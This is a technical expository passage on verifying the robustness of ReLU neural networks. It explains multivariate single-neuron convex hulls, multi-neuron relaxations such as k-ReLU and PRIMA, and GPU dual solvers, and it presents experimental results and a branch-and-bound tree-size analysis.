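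where the sum runs over the inputs in I. The first two inequalities are the same as the triangle's. The hull differs only in its upper side, where many inequalities take the place of one sloping line.

The formula comes from a path along the corners of the input box. The path starts at the corner where every input is at pi. The pre-activation z is negative there, so the neuron outputs 0. The inputs then switch to qi one at a time, in any order, and each switch raises z. The switch of input h turns the neuron on and raises its output from 0 to ℓ(I), where I is the set of inputs not yet switched. Each later switch raises the output by its full effect on z, which is wi(qi − pi). The right-hand side of the inequality is the linear function that matches the ReLU at every corner along this path.

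The inequality also holds at corners off the path. Because the ReLU bends upwards, switching an input adds at least as much to the output when more of the other inputs have already switched. The inequality uses the increase each input causes on the path, where all its predecessors have already switched. At any other corner, some of those predecessors have not switched, so the real increases are no larger. The inequality holds inside the box too, because the upward bend keeps the ReLU at or below the values interpolated between corners.

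There are n! orders in which to switch the inputs, but two orders give the same inequality if they have the same I and h. Each pair (I, h) corresponds to an edge of the box along which the neuron turns on. By the theorem, the number of pairs is between n and ⌈n/2⌉ times "n choose ⌈n/2⌉", and both limits are attainable. If the neuron is off at only one corner, there are n inequalities. If it turns on when about half of its inputs have switched, there can be 1,260 inequalities for ten inputs and about 5 × 10^30 for a hundred.

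### Finding the inequality that matters

No solver could list so many inequalities, but it only needs the ones that its current solution violates. Given a point with inputs x and output a, the separation procedure finds the inequality with the smallest right-hand side at x:

1. For each input, compute the fraction ti = (xi − pi)/(qi − pi), which is 0 at pi and 1 at qi.
2. Sort the inputs from the smallest fraction to the largest.
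3. Add them to I in that order for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above zero. The first input that would make it negative is h.
4. Compare a with the right-hand side for this I and h. If a is larger, the point violates this inequality more than any other in the family. If not, it satisfies them all.

Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show that a weighted-median algorithm reduces this to time proportional to n.

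The procedure works because every right-hand side is a sum of the fractions ti, each multiplied by some amount. The amounts must add up to u, the largest value of z on the box, and input i can receive at most wi(qi − pi). The sum is smallest when the inputs with the smallest fractions receive as much as they can and h receives the remainder. The triangle's sloping side divides the same total among all the inputs in proportion to their maximum amounts, so it is never lower than the best inequality in the family if both use the interval-arithmetic limits on z.

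The triangle can be much looser than the hull. Let the pre-activation be z = x1 + … + xn, with every input between −1 and 1. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, z is 0 and the triangle allows outputs up to n/2. The hull allows only the true output, 0, at this corner and at any other where z is zero or negative.

### The two-input maximum becomes exact

For z = x1 − x2 on the unit square, p = (0, 1) and q = (1, 0). The four values of ℓ are

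- ℓ(∅) = 1
- ℓ({1}) = 0
- ℓ({2}) = 0
- ℓ({1, 2}) = −1

Only two pairs qualify, I = {1} with h = 2, and I = {2} with h = 1. In both, ℓ(I) is zero and the last term disappears, which leaves

a ≤ x1 and a ≤ 1 − x2.

The triangle's upper side, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, is the average of these two limits. At the linear program's solution, x1 = x2 = 1 and a = 1/2, the fractions are t1 = 1 and t2 = 0. The separation procedure therefore adds input 2 to I, stops at input 1, and returns a ≤ 1 − x2, which forces a to be 0 when x2 = 1. Since x2 + a is now at most 1, the lower bound on f = 1.2 − x2 − a rises from −0.3 to 0.2, its true minimum, and the verifier can close the root without splitting.

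The bound is also exact on every other box, because f is a linear function of x1, x2 and a, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Baader and colleagues' theorem rules out exact bounds on every box for the triangle, but with the multivariate hull a network with one ReLU is enough. The linearity argument applies to any network with a single ReLU. In larger networks the hulls of different neurons interact, and the bound is generally no longer exact.

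### Two algorithms that use the hull

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers: OptC2V, which uses linear programming, and FastC2V, which uses substitution. (C2V stands for "Cut-to-Verify".) Both verifiers compute pre-activation bounds neuron by neuron.

To compute each bound, OptC2V first solves the linear program with triangles. It then runs the separation procedure on every earlier neuron, adds the most violated inequality for each as a cut, and solves the program again. It does this three times. Since the triangles remain in the program, the cuts cannot make the bound worse.

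FastC2V starts from DeepPoly's lines and substitutes backwards, which gives a bound and the network input that attains it. It then runs forward from this input, using the same lines to assign a value to every neuron, and applies the separation procedure at each one. Where it finds a violated inequality, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that inequality. Finally, it repeats the backward substitution and keeps the better of the two bounds.

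The paper includes a small example. Two inputs between −1 and 1 feed two neurons:

- a1 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 + 1)
- a2 = ReLU(−x1 + 0.5)

The first two neurons feed a third, a3 = ReLU(−1.5a1 + a2 + 0.5), and the goal is an upper bound on a2 + a3 + 1. Interval arithmetic gives 4.5. DeepPoly gives 4, attained at the input (−1, −1), where the forward pass assigns a1 = 1, a2 = 1.5 and a3 = 1.5. The separation procedure returns the inequality a3 ≤ 2 − (2/3)a1, which limits a3 to 4/3 at this point. Adding this inequality lowers the bound to about 3.83. The true maximum is 3.

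Replacing a line can also make the relaxation worse in places. When a1 and a2 are both 0, the new line allows a3 to reach 2, while the old one limited it to 1.5. A linear program can use both inequalities, but substitution can use only one, so improvement is not guaranteed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that repeating the replacement more than once did not help, and they suggest this trade-off as a possible reason.

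### More images verified than the barrier allows

The experiments cover the first 1,000 test images for each network, excluding those that the network misclassifies. The baseline, "Triangle LP" in the table, is LP-ALL, so its results show the limit set by the convex relaxation barrier. The last column counts the images for which a gradient attack found no adversarial example, which is an upper bound on the number that any sound verifier can verify.

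| Network | Neurons | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 510 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | 810 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 1,010 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 1,610 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 831 |
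| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 482 |

OptC2V verified more images than the triangle program on every network, and more than twice as many on the smallest. FastC2V verified more than the triangle program on six of the seven networks, although it uses only two inequalities per neuron. It was also much faster, averaging 57 seconds per image on the 9×200 network, against 2,825 for the triangle program and 3,451 for OptC2V. Across the networks, OptC2V took between 1.2 and 4.1 times as long as the triangle program.

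The gains are largest on the first five networks, which were trained normally. The CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially, and ConvBig was trained with DiffAI, a form of certification training. On ConvBig, the triangle program already verified 743 of the at most 831 images that could be verified, so there was little left to gain, and FastC2V verified fewer than the triangle program. On the 6×100 network, even OptC2V verified only about half of the images for which the attack found no adversarial example. The attack may have missed some adversarial examples, but the looseness of the hull probably also explains a good part of this gap.

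Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also trained 16 networks from different random starting weights for each of three MNIST architectures. Both algorithms performed well across these networks and different sizes of pixel change. The figures for the convolutional networks need some caution, because very small weights made the linear programs numerically unstable. For both linear-programming methods, the researchers set weights and computed bounds below 0.00001 to zero, so the programs describe slightly altered networks.

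### Solving the relaxation on a graphics processor

Branch-and-bound must compute a bound at thousands of nodes, so almost an hour per image is too slow. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) replaced the linear-programming solver with two methods that run on a graphics processor. Both methods work on the dual problem, so they can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. But the dual is difficult to solve because the exponentially many inequalities give it exponentially many multipliers.

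Their first method, Active Set, keeps nearly all the multipliers at zero and stores only a few. It begins with the triangle's multipliers and repeats three steps:

1. Find the point that minimises the dual objective for the current multipliers. The objective splits into separate terms for the hidden neurons' variables, so the solver moves each of these to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The network's inputs need a separate minimisation, which is also easy for the usual input regions.
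2. Adjust the stored multipliers in the direction that raises the bound, and set any that become negative to zero.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, run the separation procedure at the current point and add multipliers for the most violated inequalities.

The third step chooses the most violated inequality because raising its multiplier gives the fastest immediate improvement in the bound. The rate at which the bound rises with a multiplier equals the amount by which the current point violates the corresponding inequality. Active Set adds new multipliers before the stored ones reach their best values, because even at those values the current point may not solve the linear program. In the tests of bound quality, De Palma and colleagues limited the method to seven cuts.

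Active Set needs more memory with each addition. The second method, Saddle Point, avoids this by storing a few sums of the multipliers instead of the individual multipliers, which is enough because the dual objective depends only on those sums. Each step moves all the multipliers part of the way towards a setting in which at most one upper inequality per neuron has a non-zero multiplier. The separation procedure identifies that inequality, so the method can update the sums without listing the others. However, Saddle Point must cap the total of each neuron's multipliers. If the cap is too low, the method cannot reach the best bound, and in practice the researchers set the cap with a rule of thumb.

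Both methods consist mostly of the matrix operations used to run and train networks, so a graphics processor can handle all the neurons of a layer together, and hundreds of branch-and-bound nodes at once. The cuts add some work because each one uses only some of a neuron's weights. In a convolutional layer, where many neurons share one small filter, the filter therefore has to change as it moves across the image, and De Palma and colleagues had to write special code for this.

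The bounds from Active Set and Saddle Point were compared with those from Gurobi, a commercial solver, on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. Gurobi solved the triangle program and then added one cut per neuron. Active Set reached better bounds on average in about a twentieth of the time, and it also beat Gurobi when both ran on CPUs. Saddle Point did less well with a small time budget, but the difference shrank as the budget grew.

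These comparisons are less direct evidence about the barrier than the 2020 experiments. De Palma and colleagues call their triangle baseline the convex barrier, but they took its pre-activation bounds from interval arithmetic or Wong and Kolter's method, whichever was tighter. The baseline therefore corresponds to LP-LAST, and LP-ALL might give a higher bound.

Pre-activation bounds matter for the hull too, because its inequalities use only the limits on a neuron's inputs and treat those inputs as independent. As a result, the original hull formulation can give a weaker bound than the triangle relaxation. De Palma and colleagues constructed an example with two hidden layers of two neurons. One second-layer neuron receives −2a1 + a2, where a1 lies between 0 and 1 and a2 between 0 and 3. These ranges alone would allow a pre-activation of 3, but a2 is 3 only when a1 is 1. A linear program over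 the first layer's triangles lowers the limit to 2.25. With pre-activation bounds computed this way, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −1.2273 on the network's output, and the original hull formulation gives −1.2857. The true minimum is −1. Keeping the triangle's inequalities alongside the hull's, as both dual solvers do, solves the problem.

### Still one ReLU at a time

Researchers disagree on what to call this relaxation. De Palma and colleagues follow Tjandraatmadja and colleagues in calling it single-neuron. The definition in *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) fits this usage because it reserves "multi-neuron" for methods that approximate several nonlinearities jointly. Mao and colleagues place it closer to the multi-neuron methods. They study a multi-neuron relaxation that limits how many outputs a constraint may contain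 but not how many inputs, and they note that the 2020 paper by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues uses similar tricks.

The hull gives no improvement for the network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). Each neuron has a single input, so x and z are equal. With x between −1 and 1, ℓ(∅) = 1 and ℓ({1}) = −1, so the only inequality in the family is a ≤ (x + 1)/2, the triangle's upper side. The lower bound stays at −0.5 because neither neuron's hull contains a constraint that involves both outputs.

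## What is gained by relaxing several neurons together?

Without splitting, a verifier can raise the bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) above −0.5 only if it has a constraint that involves both outputs. In *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019) introduced k-ReLU, which produces such constraints. It takes k neurons from the same layer and computes the convex hull of all their pre-activations and outputs together. With k = 1, the result is the triangle.

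In the network that always outputs zero, both pre-activations equal x, so z1 = z2. A group of two neurons has four combinations of states:

- If both neurons are off, both outputs are 0.
- If both are on, both outputs equal x.
- If one is on and the other off, x must be 0, and both outputs are again 0. This covers the two remaining combinations.

The outputs a1 and a2 are always equal. Since a1 = a2 is a linear equation, it also holds everywhere in the convex hull, and the linear program can include it as a constraint. This raises the lower bound on a1 − a2 from −0.5 to 0, the true minimum.

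This works because the relaxation uses the constraint z1 = z2. If the only constraints were that each pre-activation lies between −1 and 1, the pair could be anywhere in a square, and the joint hull would be the product of the two separate triangles, because the convex hull of a product of two sets is the product of their convex hulls. A joint relaxation therefore needs the group's input polytope, a bounded region defined by linear inequalities that describes which pre-activations can occur together.

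### A constraint on the sum of two outputs

Singh and colleagues give an example in which two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, feed two neurons with pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Each pre-activation can range from −2 to 2, but they cannot both be large, because |z1| + |z2| is at most 2.

A ReLU's output equals (z + |z|)/2. Adding the outputs of the two neurons gives

a1 + a2 = (z1 + z2)/2 + (|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

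The two triangles together give only a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2. For example, when both pre-activations are 0, the triangles allow each neuron to output 1, for a sum of 2, while the joint constraint limits the sum to 1.

The property to prove is that a1 + 2a2 never exceeds 4. The triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5, attained at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. At that point, the first neuron outputs 0, but its triangle allows 1. The joint constraint limits a1 + a2 to at most x1 + 1, and therefore to at most 2. Since a2 is also at most 2, the upper bound becomes 4, which is the true maximum.

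### Why the groups have to stay small

The tightest convex relaxation of a whole layer treats all its neurons as one group. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2^n combinations of states. Each combination gives a polytope on which the layer is linear, and the relaxation is the convex hull of their union.

Smaller groups require less computation, but the amount still grows quickly with group size. A group of k neurons has k pre-activations and k outputs, so its hull has 2k dimensions. Three neurons require the hull of up to eight polytopes in six dimensions, and ten require the hull of up to 1,024 in twenty. In the worst case, the running time of the best exact algorithms grows roughly as the number of vertices to the power k. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard algorithm already takes several minutes for one group of four ReLUs.

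Singh and colleagues divide a layer into small groups and compute exact hulls for only two or three neurons at a time. For a group of five, they compute the hulls of all ten triples within it and combine the constraints. The result is less precise than the hull of all five neurons but more precise than the hull of a single triple.

The verifier kPoly uses k-ReLU. It first runs DeepPoly, the fast substitution method, and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it adds the joint constraints to a linear program for the whole network. On fully connected networks, it also solves linear programs to tighten the pre-activation bounds.

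Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the bounds by computing a box containing the outputs of a nine-layer MNIST network. Its volume was 4.5 × 10^14 with triangles, 5.1 × 10^7 with pairs of neurons and 3.0 × 10^5 with triples. The volumes differ so much partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. The geometric mean of the output ranges shrank by a factor of about five with pairs and eight with triples.

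Singh and colleagues also ran kPoly on the first 100 images for a small convolutional network. It verified 20 images with triangles and 35 with joint constraints. The choice of groups made little difference in this test. They normally group the neurons with the largest triangles together, but kPoly still verified 34 images with random groups.

### How PRIMA chooses groups and describes their inputs

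PRIMA replaces kPoly's few exact hulls with many approximate ones. It is based on the observation that many small, overlapping groups of neurons can capture most of the dependencies in a layer. kPoly's groups are mostly disjoint, so many pairs of neurons never appear together in a constraint.

PRIMA sorts a layer's unstable neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations and divides them into sets. In the 2021 experiments on ReLU networks, each set had 50 or 100 neurons. Within each set, PRIMA selects groups of three and limits how many neurons two groups may share. A set of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three. If two groups may share at most one neuron, each pair of neurons can occur in only one group, so PRIMA can select at most 1,650 groups.

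Each group then needs an input polytope. Computing the exact set of pre-activations that can occur together usually takes too much computation, so PRIMA follows k-ReLU in using an octahedral approximation. It multiplies each pre-activation by −1, 0 or 1, adds the results, and computes an upper bound on the sum with a fast method such as DeepPoly. Doing this for every choice of multipliers except all zeros gives 3^k − 1 inequalities for a group of k neurons, or 26 for three.

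For the network that always outputs zero, the approximation is exact because the inequalities include z1 − z2 ≤ 0 and z2 − z1 ≤ 0. It is inexact for a slightly different network, 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x), which also outputs zero for every x. For x between −1 and 1, the triangle lower bound of this network is −1. The octahedral inequalities put z2 within 1 of z1 but do not include the constraint z2 = 2z1, so the joint hull built from them raises the bound only to −0.5. Adding that constraint would raise it to 0.

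### Splitting, bounding and lifting

PRIMA next computes a joint relaxation of the group's outputs with a procedure called the Split-Bound-Lift Method. Müller and colleagues illustrate it with two neurons whose input polytope is

|z1 + z2| ≤ 2, |z1 − z2| ≤ 2 and z2 ≤ 1.2.

PRIMA splits the polytope along z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 into four pieces. Both neurons have a fixed state in each piece.

The bound step adds one output at a time, starting with a2, which equals z2 in the pieces where z2 is positive and 0 in the others. Adding a2 gives each piece a third dimension.

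**Lift.** It then merges the pieces in pairs. The two pieces with z1 ≤ 0 differ only in the state of the second neuron, and their convex hull includes the inequality

a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

This inequality bounds the second neuron's output in terms of the first neuron's pre-activation. When z1 = −1, for example, z2 cannot exceed 1, and at z2 = 0 the inequality limits a2 to 0.5, whereas the triangle allows 0.75. PRIMA merges the two pieces with z1 ≥ 0 in the same way.

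Two three-dimensional polytopes remain. PRIMA adds a1 to both as a fourth dimension, setting it to 0 in the first and to z1 in the second, and then merges them. The final relaxation includes a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1, the same joint constraint as in the k-ReLU example.

With three neurons, PRIMA merges eight pieces in seven steps. Four of these steps are in four dimensions, two are in five and only the last is in six. A direct computation would be entirely in six dimensions, where polytopes tend to have more vertices and inequalities.

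The same procedure works for curved activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. PRIMA splits their range in two and places straight lines above and below the curve in each part, so the bounding step is also approximate.

### An approximate hull that remains sound

Each merge requires the convex hull of two polytopes. If the computed hull is too small, it may exclude values the network can produce, which would make the resulting proof invalid. PRIMA's approximation, the Partial Double Description Method, can make the hull too large but never too small.

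An inequality holds on the convex hull of two polytopes exactly when it holds on both polytopes. The method therefore searches for inequalities that hold on both:

1. Take the inequalities that define the first polytope and check them against the vertices of the second. Keep those that hold there.
2. Pair each inequality that holds strictly on the second polytope with each one that fails. Form a weighted average of the two, and shift the weight towards the failing one until the average just touches the second polytope. Keep this average, which holds on both polytopes.
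3. Repeat the procedure with the two polytopes exchanged, and combine the results.
4. Discard an inequality if another one touches the polytopes at all the same vertices, and possibly at more.

Every inequality that survives is valid for the hull, so the relaxation is sound. It may be larger than necessary because the search can miss some of the inequalities that define the exact hull.

Müller and colleagues describe these steps in terms of dual polytopes, in which vertices and inequalities exchange roles. The usual exact method takes the constraints of one dual polytope and adds them individually to the other, and the number of vertices can grow quadratically with each addition. PRIMA processes all the constraints together, so this growth happens only once. The result is exact in up to three dimensions, and the running time is polynomial in the number of vertices and inequalities.

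On about 400 groups of three neurons from a single MNIST image, PRIMA's procedure was on average 200 times faster than computing the exact hull, and its relaxations had only a few percent more volume. Both methods produced relaxations with about a third of the volume of the triangle relaxation. PRIMA also produced a quarter as many constraints as the exact hull, which made the final linear program easier to solve. In a test on 100 images, PRIMA verified as many images as the exact method in an eighth of the total running time.

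Finally, PRIMA adds the constraints from all groups to a linear program that encodes the weighted sums exactly, and uses this program to bound the correct class's lead over every other class.

### More images verified, at a higher cost than DeepPoly

The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method verified, with the average time per image in parentheses. The DeepPoly results come from Singh and colleagues, and the others come from the comparison by Müller and colleagues. The last column is an upper limit on how many images any sound verifier could verify.

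| Network | Training | DeepPoly | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | Normal | 160 (0.3 s) | 441 (307 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×100 | Normal | 182 (0.4 s) | 369 (171 s) | 428 (301 s) | 820 |
| MNIST 6×200 | Normal | 292 (0.5 s) | 574 (187 s) | 690 (224 s) | 901 |
| MNIST 9×200 | Normal | 259 (0.9 s) | 506 (464 s) | 624 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST ConvBig | Certification | 711 (21 s) | 736 (40 s) | 775 (11 s) | 804 |
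| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | Adversarial | 359 (4 s) | 399 (86 s) | 446 (13 s) | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | Adversarial | 421 (43 s) | 459 (346 s) | 483 (176 s) | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | Certification | 243 (12 s) | 245 (91 s) | 249 (64 s) | 290 |

PRIMA verified more images than kPoly on every network. It also verified more than OptC2V, the linear-programming verifier based on the multivariate hull, on all six networks for which both have results. The gains are largest on the normally trained networks. On the ResNet, even DeepPoly verified 243 of at most 290 images, so there was little room for improvement.

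The times are only roughly comparable, because the kPoly figures are those published in 2019, measured on different machines. PRIMA also used a graphics processor for the convolutional networks, which may be why it appears faster than DeepPoly on MNIST ConvBig.

Joint constraints account for only part of the improvement over single-neuron methods. On the fully connected networks, kPoly and PRIMA both use mixed-integer programming to tighten the pre-activation bounds in the second layer, which treats some neurons exactly instead of relaxing them. PRIMA also exactly encodes some neurons near the end of the convolutional networks. The earlier test on 100 images better isolates the effect of joint constraints, because both versions of kPoly used the same pre-activation bounds and differed only in the final linear program.

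Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, which combines single-neuron bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor, and found mixed results. On CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, β-CROWN verified 462 images in an average of 26 seconds each, and PRIMA verified 446 in 13 seconds each. On another CIFAR-10 network, trained partly with adversarial examples, PRIMA verified 57 of 100 images in 88 seconds each, and β-CROWN verified 43 in 220 seconds each. On a larger, adversarially trained network, β-CROWN verified 46 images and PRIMA verified 43. Splitting can compensate for weaker constraints when the verifier can bound many nodes quickly. Ferrari and colleagues later combined the two approaches by using PRIMA's constraints inside a search tree.

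Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with DeepPoly on sigmoid and tanh networks, using 100 MNIST images per network. PRIMA verified between 14 and 34 more images per network than DeepPoly. On a nine-layer tanh network, DeepPoly verified 18 images in an average time of 0.4 seconds, while PRIMA verified 52 in an average of 183 seconds.

PRIMA also tightened the bounds for a network with about 107,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. When each pixel could change by 2/255 of its full range, a fast single-neuron method bounded the angle to a range 19.6 degrees wide, and PRIMA narrowed it to 16.5 degrees. This is a useful improvement, but 16.5 degrees is still a wide range for a steering command.

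The 2022 version of PRIMA, by Müller and colleagues, reports a maximum gain of 20% on ReLU networks, up from 14% in the 2021 version. The maximum gains for sigmoid and tanh stayed at 30% and 34%.

### Fewer groups and faster hulls

Some of PRIMA's groups contribute nothing. Tang, Zheng and Liu call a group redundant if its constraints already follow from those of other groups (*Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, 2023). In their example with three neurons, the constraints from two of the three pairs imply those from the third. The octahedral inequalities in this example exclude nothing that the individual ranges of the pre-activations don't already exclude. The exact joint hull of each pair is therefore just the two neurons' separate triangle relaxations combined, so no pair adds a constraint that links its neurons.

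Finding every redundant group would require computing all the hulls first. Tang and colleagues instead estimate how large each hull would be, on the assumption that smaller hulls give more useful constraints. For a group of k neurons, they compute two limits on the hull's volume:

- The lower limit is the product of the ranges of all pre-activations and outputs, divided by (2k)!.
- The upper limit is the volume of the input polytope multiplied by the ranges of the outputs.

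The verifier FaGMR considers each neuron's possible groups in turn. It drops any group whose lower limit is at least as large as the upper limit of a group already selected. It can also replace its current selection when a new group is clearly smaller. In an example with five neurons, this reduces ten possible pairs to six.

Volume is an imperfect measure of usefulness because a neuron with a narrow range gives a small hull even if its triangle was already tight. This rule can therefore favour neurons whose relaxations can't be tightened much. kPoly instead starts with the largest triangles. In the experiments, though, FaGMR verified at least as many images as PRIMA on every benchmark and took 11.2% less time on average. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, it reduced the average number of groups from about 7,000 to 1,100 and the time from 408 to 199 seconds, and it still verified 158 of 161 images.

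Tang and colleagues also ran PRIMA with every possible triple. On the MNIST 6×200 network, this verified 959 images, one more than PRIMA's default selection, and took about 107 seconds per image instead of 69. On the 9×100 network, it verified 20 fewer images than the default, because it ran out of memory on 20. Most of the additional triples seem to contribute very little.

Selecting fewer groups also reduces the work of the linear-programming solver, which often accounts for most of the running time. On the MNIST 5×100 network with the larger pixel changes, PRIMA took about 6,400 seconds to generate constraints for all the images and 39,000 seconds to solve the linear programs. FaGMR reduced these times to 2,800 and 35,800 seconds. A faster hull algorithm therefore has a limited effect on the total time for this network unless it also produces fewer constraints.

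*ReLU Hull Approximation*, by Ma, Li and Bai (2024), addresses both problems. The lower faces of a ReLU's hull are the function's own linear pieces, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, so there is no need to search for them. The method, WraLU, uses the edges and vertices of these faces to construct adjacent upper faces. The lower and upper faces together form a polytope around the exact hull. When built into PRIMA, WraLU reduced the number of constraints by up to half, with comparable or better precision.

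A later method, WraAct, extends this work to sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and other activation functions. Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions*, report that it verifies up to 20 more images than PRIMA on a benchmark of 100. WraAct can approximate an eight-dimensional hull within ten seconds.

### Why neither kind of hull contains the other

The multivariate hull and the joint hull both go beyond the convex relaxation barrier, but they add different information. The table compares them on two small networks, using exact hulls throughout. The joint hull covers only unstable neurons.

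| Relaxation | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | 1.2 − max(x1, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Multivariate hull of each neuron | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Joint hull of the unstable neurons | 0 | −0.3 |
| True minimum | 0 | 0.2 |

The multivariate hull keeps a neuron's inputs separate but cannot express relations between outputs, such as a1 = a2. The joint hull can, but it depends on the inputs only through the group's pre-activations. The network for max(x1, x2) has one unstable neuron, with pre-activation x1 − x2, so the joint hull reduces to the triangle and the bound stays at −0.3.

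The second result depends on excluding stable neurons. Suppose the network also passes x2 through a ReLU, which is always on because x2 is never negative. A group containing both neurons would have the pre-activations x1 − x2 and x2, which together determine x1 and x2. The joint hull would include a ≤ 1 − x2, the same inequality as in the multivariate hull, and the bound would rise to 0.2. PRIMA excludes stable neurons from its groups because it can represent each of them exactly, so it would miss this constraint.

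On some networks, either hull is enough. In the k-ReLU example, the multivariate hull gives a1 ≤ 1 + x2, a2 ≤ 1 − x2 and a2 ≤ 1 + x1. Adding them gives a1 + 2a2 ≤ 3 + x1 ≤ 4, the same bound as the joint constraint.

The multivariate hull treats a neuron's inputs as independent, so it can effectively capture dependencies across only one weighted sum at a time, as Müller and colleagues point out. In deeper networks, PRIMA's octahedral inequalities can also reflect dependencies from earlier layers, because PRIMA computes them by substituting back through those layers.

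*Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) extends the multivariate hull to S-shaped functions such as sigmoid. PRIMA's joint constraints already covered such functions.

A verifier can include both kinds of constraint in one linear program and use whichever is tighter at each point. The joint hull of several neurons over all their inputs would be at least as tight as either kind, but it would have far more dimensions. Mao and colleagues prove that even multi-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for every ReLU network.

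### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations connect neurons through products of their outputs. They describe a ReLU by a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0, and replace each product with a variable. These variables form a matrix that must be positive semidefinite, a condition the real products always satisfy. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the basic version still gives a bound of −0.5. However, a1 and a2 − x are never negative, so their product isn't either, and the same is true of a2 and a1 − x. Adding these two conditions to the relaxation forces a1 = a2 and raises the bound to 0. The main drawback is the size of the problem, since a full matrix for a thousand neurons has about a million entries. In 2019, Singh and colleagues wrote that semidefinite methods did not scale to the large networks in their experiments. Two years later, Müller and colleagues reported that SDP-FO, a newer semidefinite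 verifier, took many hours per image and that β-CROWN outperformed it. Running such a slow method at every node of a large search tree would be impractical.

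## How does the bound at each node set the size of the tree?

A tighter relaxation usually takes longer to solve, and branch-and-bound solves it at every node. The extra time is worthwhile only if the finished tree has fewer nodes. The size of the tree depends largely on how far the bound falls short at the root and how much each split raises it.

Let G be the shortfall at the root, so the root's lower bound is −G. Suppose no split raises the bound by more than Δ in either child. A node k splits below the root then has a bound of at most −G + kΔ. A leaf must have a bound above zero, so every leaf is at least G/Δ splits below the root. If a binary tree has no leaf above depth k, it has all 2^k nodes at depth k, and each of these is a leaf or has leaves below it. The finished tree therefore has at least 2^(G/Δ) leaves. With G = 5 and Δ = 0.5, for example, it has at least 1,024. Each split turns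 one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes.

By the same reasoning, if every split raises the bound by at least δ in both children, no path has more than G/δ + 1 splits, so the tree has at most 2^(G/δ + 1) leaves.

A wider margin reduces the shortfall, so each additional Δ of margin halves the minimum number of leaves. When a property barely holds, the margin is almost zero, and splitting has to remove nearly the whole gap at least on the path to the input where f is smallest.

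The argument does not cover splits where no input satisfies one child's conditions. That child closes immediately, however large the shortfall was, so no finite Δ applies to it.

### Splits that help one child more than the other

The two children of a split rarely gain the same amount. In *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015) study this case for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some variables must take whole-number values. They assume that every split raises the bound by a in one child and by b in the other, at any depth. The number of leaves L then depends only on the remaining shortfall:

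L(G) = L(G − a) + L(G − b),

where L is 1 once the shortfall is zero or less. The number of leaves grows in proportion to φ^G, where φ is the number greater than 1 that satisfies

φ^(−a) + φ^(−b) = 1.

To see why, we give the root a weight of 1. When a node splits, we pass the fraction φ^(−a) of its weight to the child that gains a, and the fraction φ^(−b) to the other child. These fractions add up to 1, so the weights of all the leaves do too. A leaf where the bound has risen by g in total has weight φ^(−g). Since g is at least G at every leaf, no leaf weighs more than φ^(−G), so there are at least φ^G leaves. If b is the larger gain, g is also less than G + b, because the leaf's parent was still open, so there are fewer than φ^(G + b) leaves.

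With equal gains of Δ, φ is 2^(1/Δ), which gives 2^(G/Δ) again. With gains of 1 and 2, φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the leaf counts are Fibonacci numbers. *Further Results on an Abstract Model for Branching* (2019) relates φ to Kullmann's older τ-value, which researchers use to analyse algorithms for logical satisfiability.

If the two gains have a fixed sum, an even split is best. For gains that add up to 16, Le Bodic and Nemhauser give φ = 1.0926 for the pair 6 and 10, and φ = 1.1468 for the pair 1 and 15. At a shortfall of 100, φ^G is about 7,000 for 6 and 10 and about 890,000 for 1 and 15.

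An uneven split can still be better if its larger gain is large enough. Solvers commonly choose the split with the highest product of the two gains, so they would choose gains of 10 and 10, with a product of 100, over gains of 2 and 49, with a product of 98. The even split gives the smaller tree for shortfalls up to 40, but at a shortfall of 1,000 its tree is 323 million times larger than the uneven split's.

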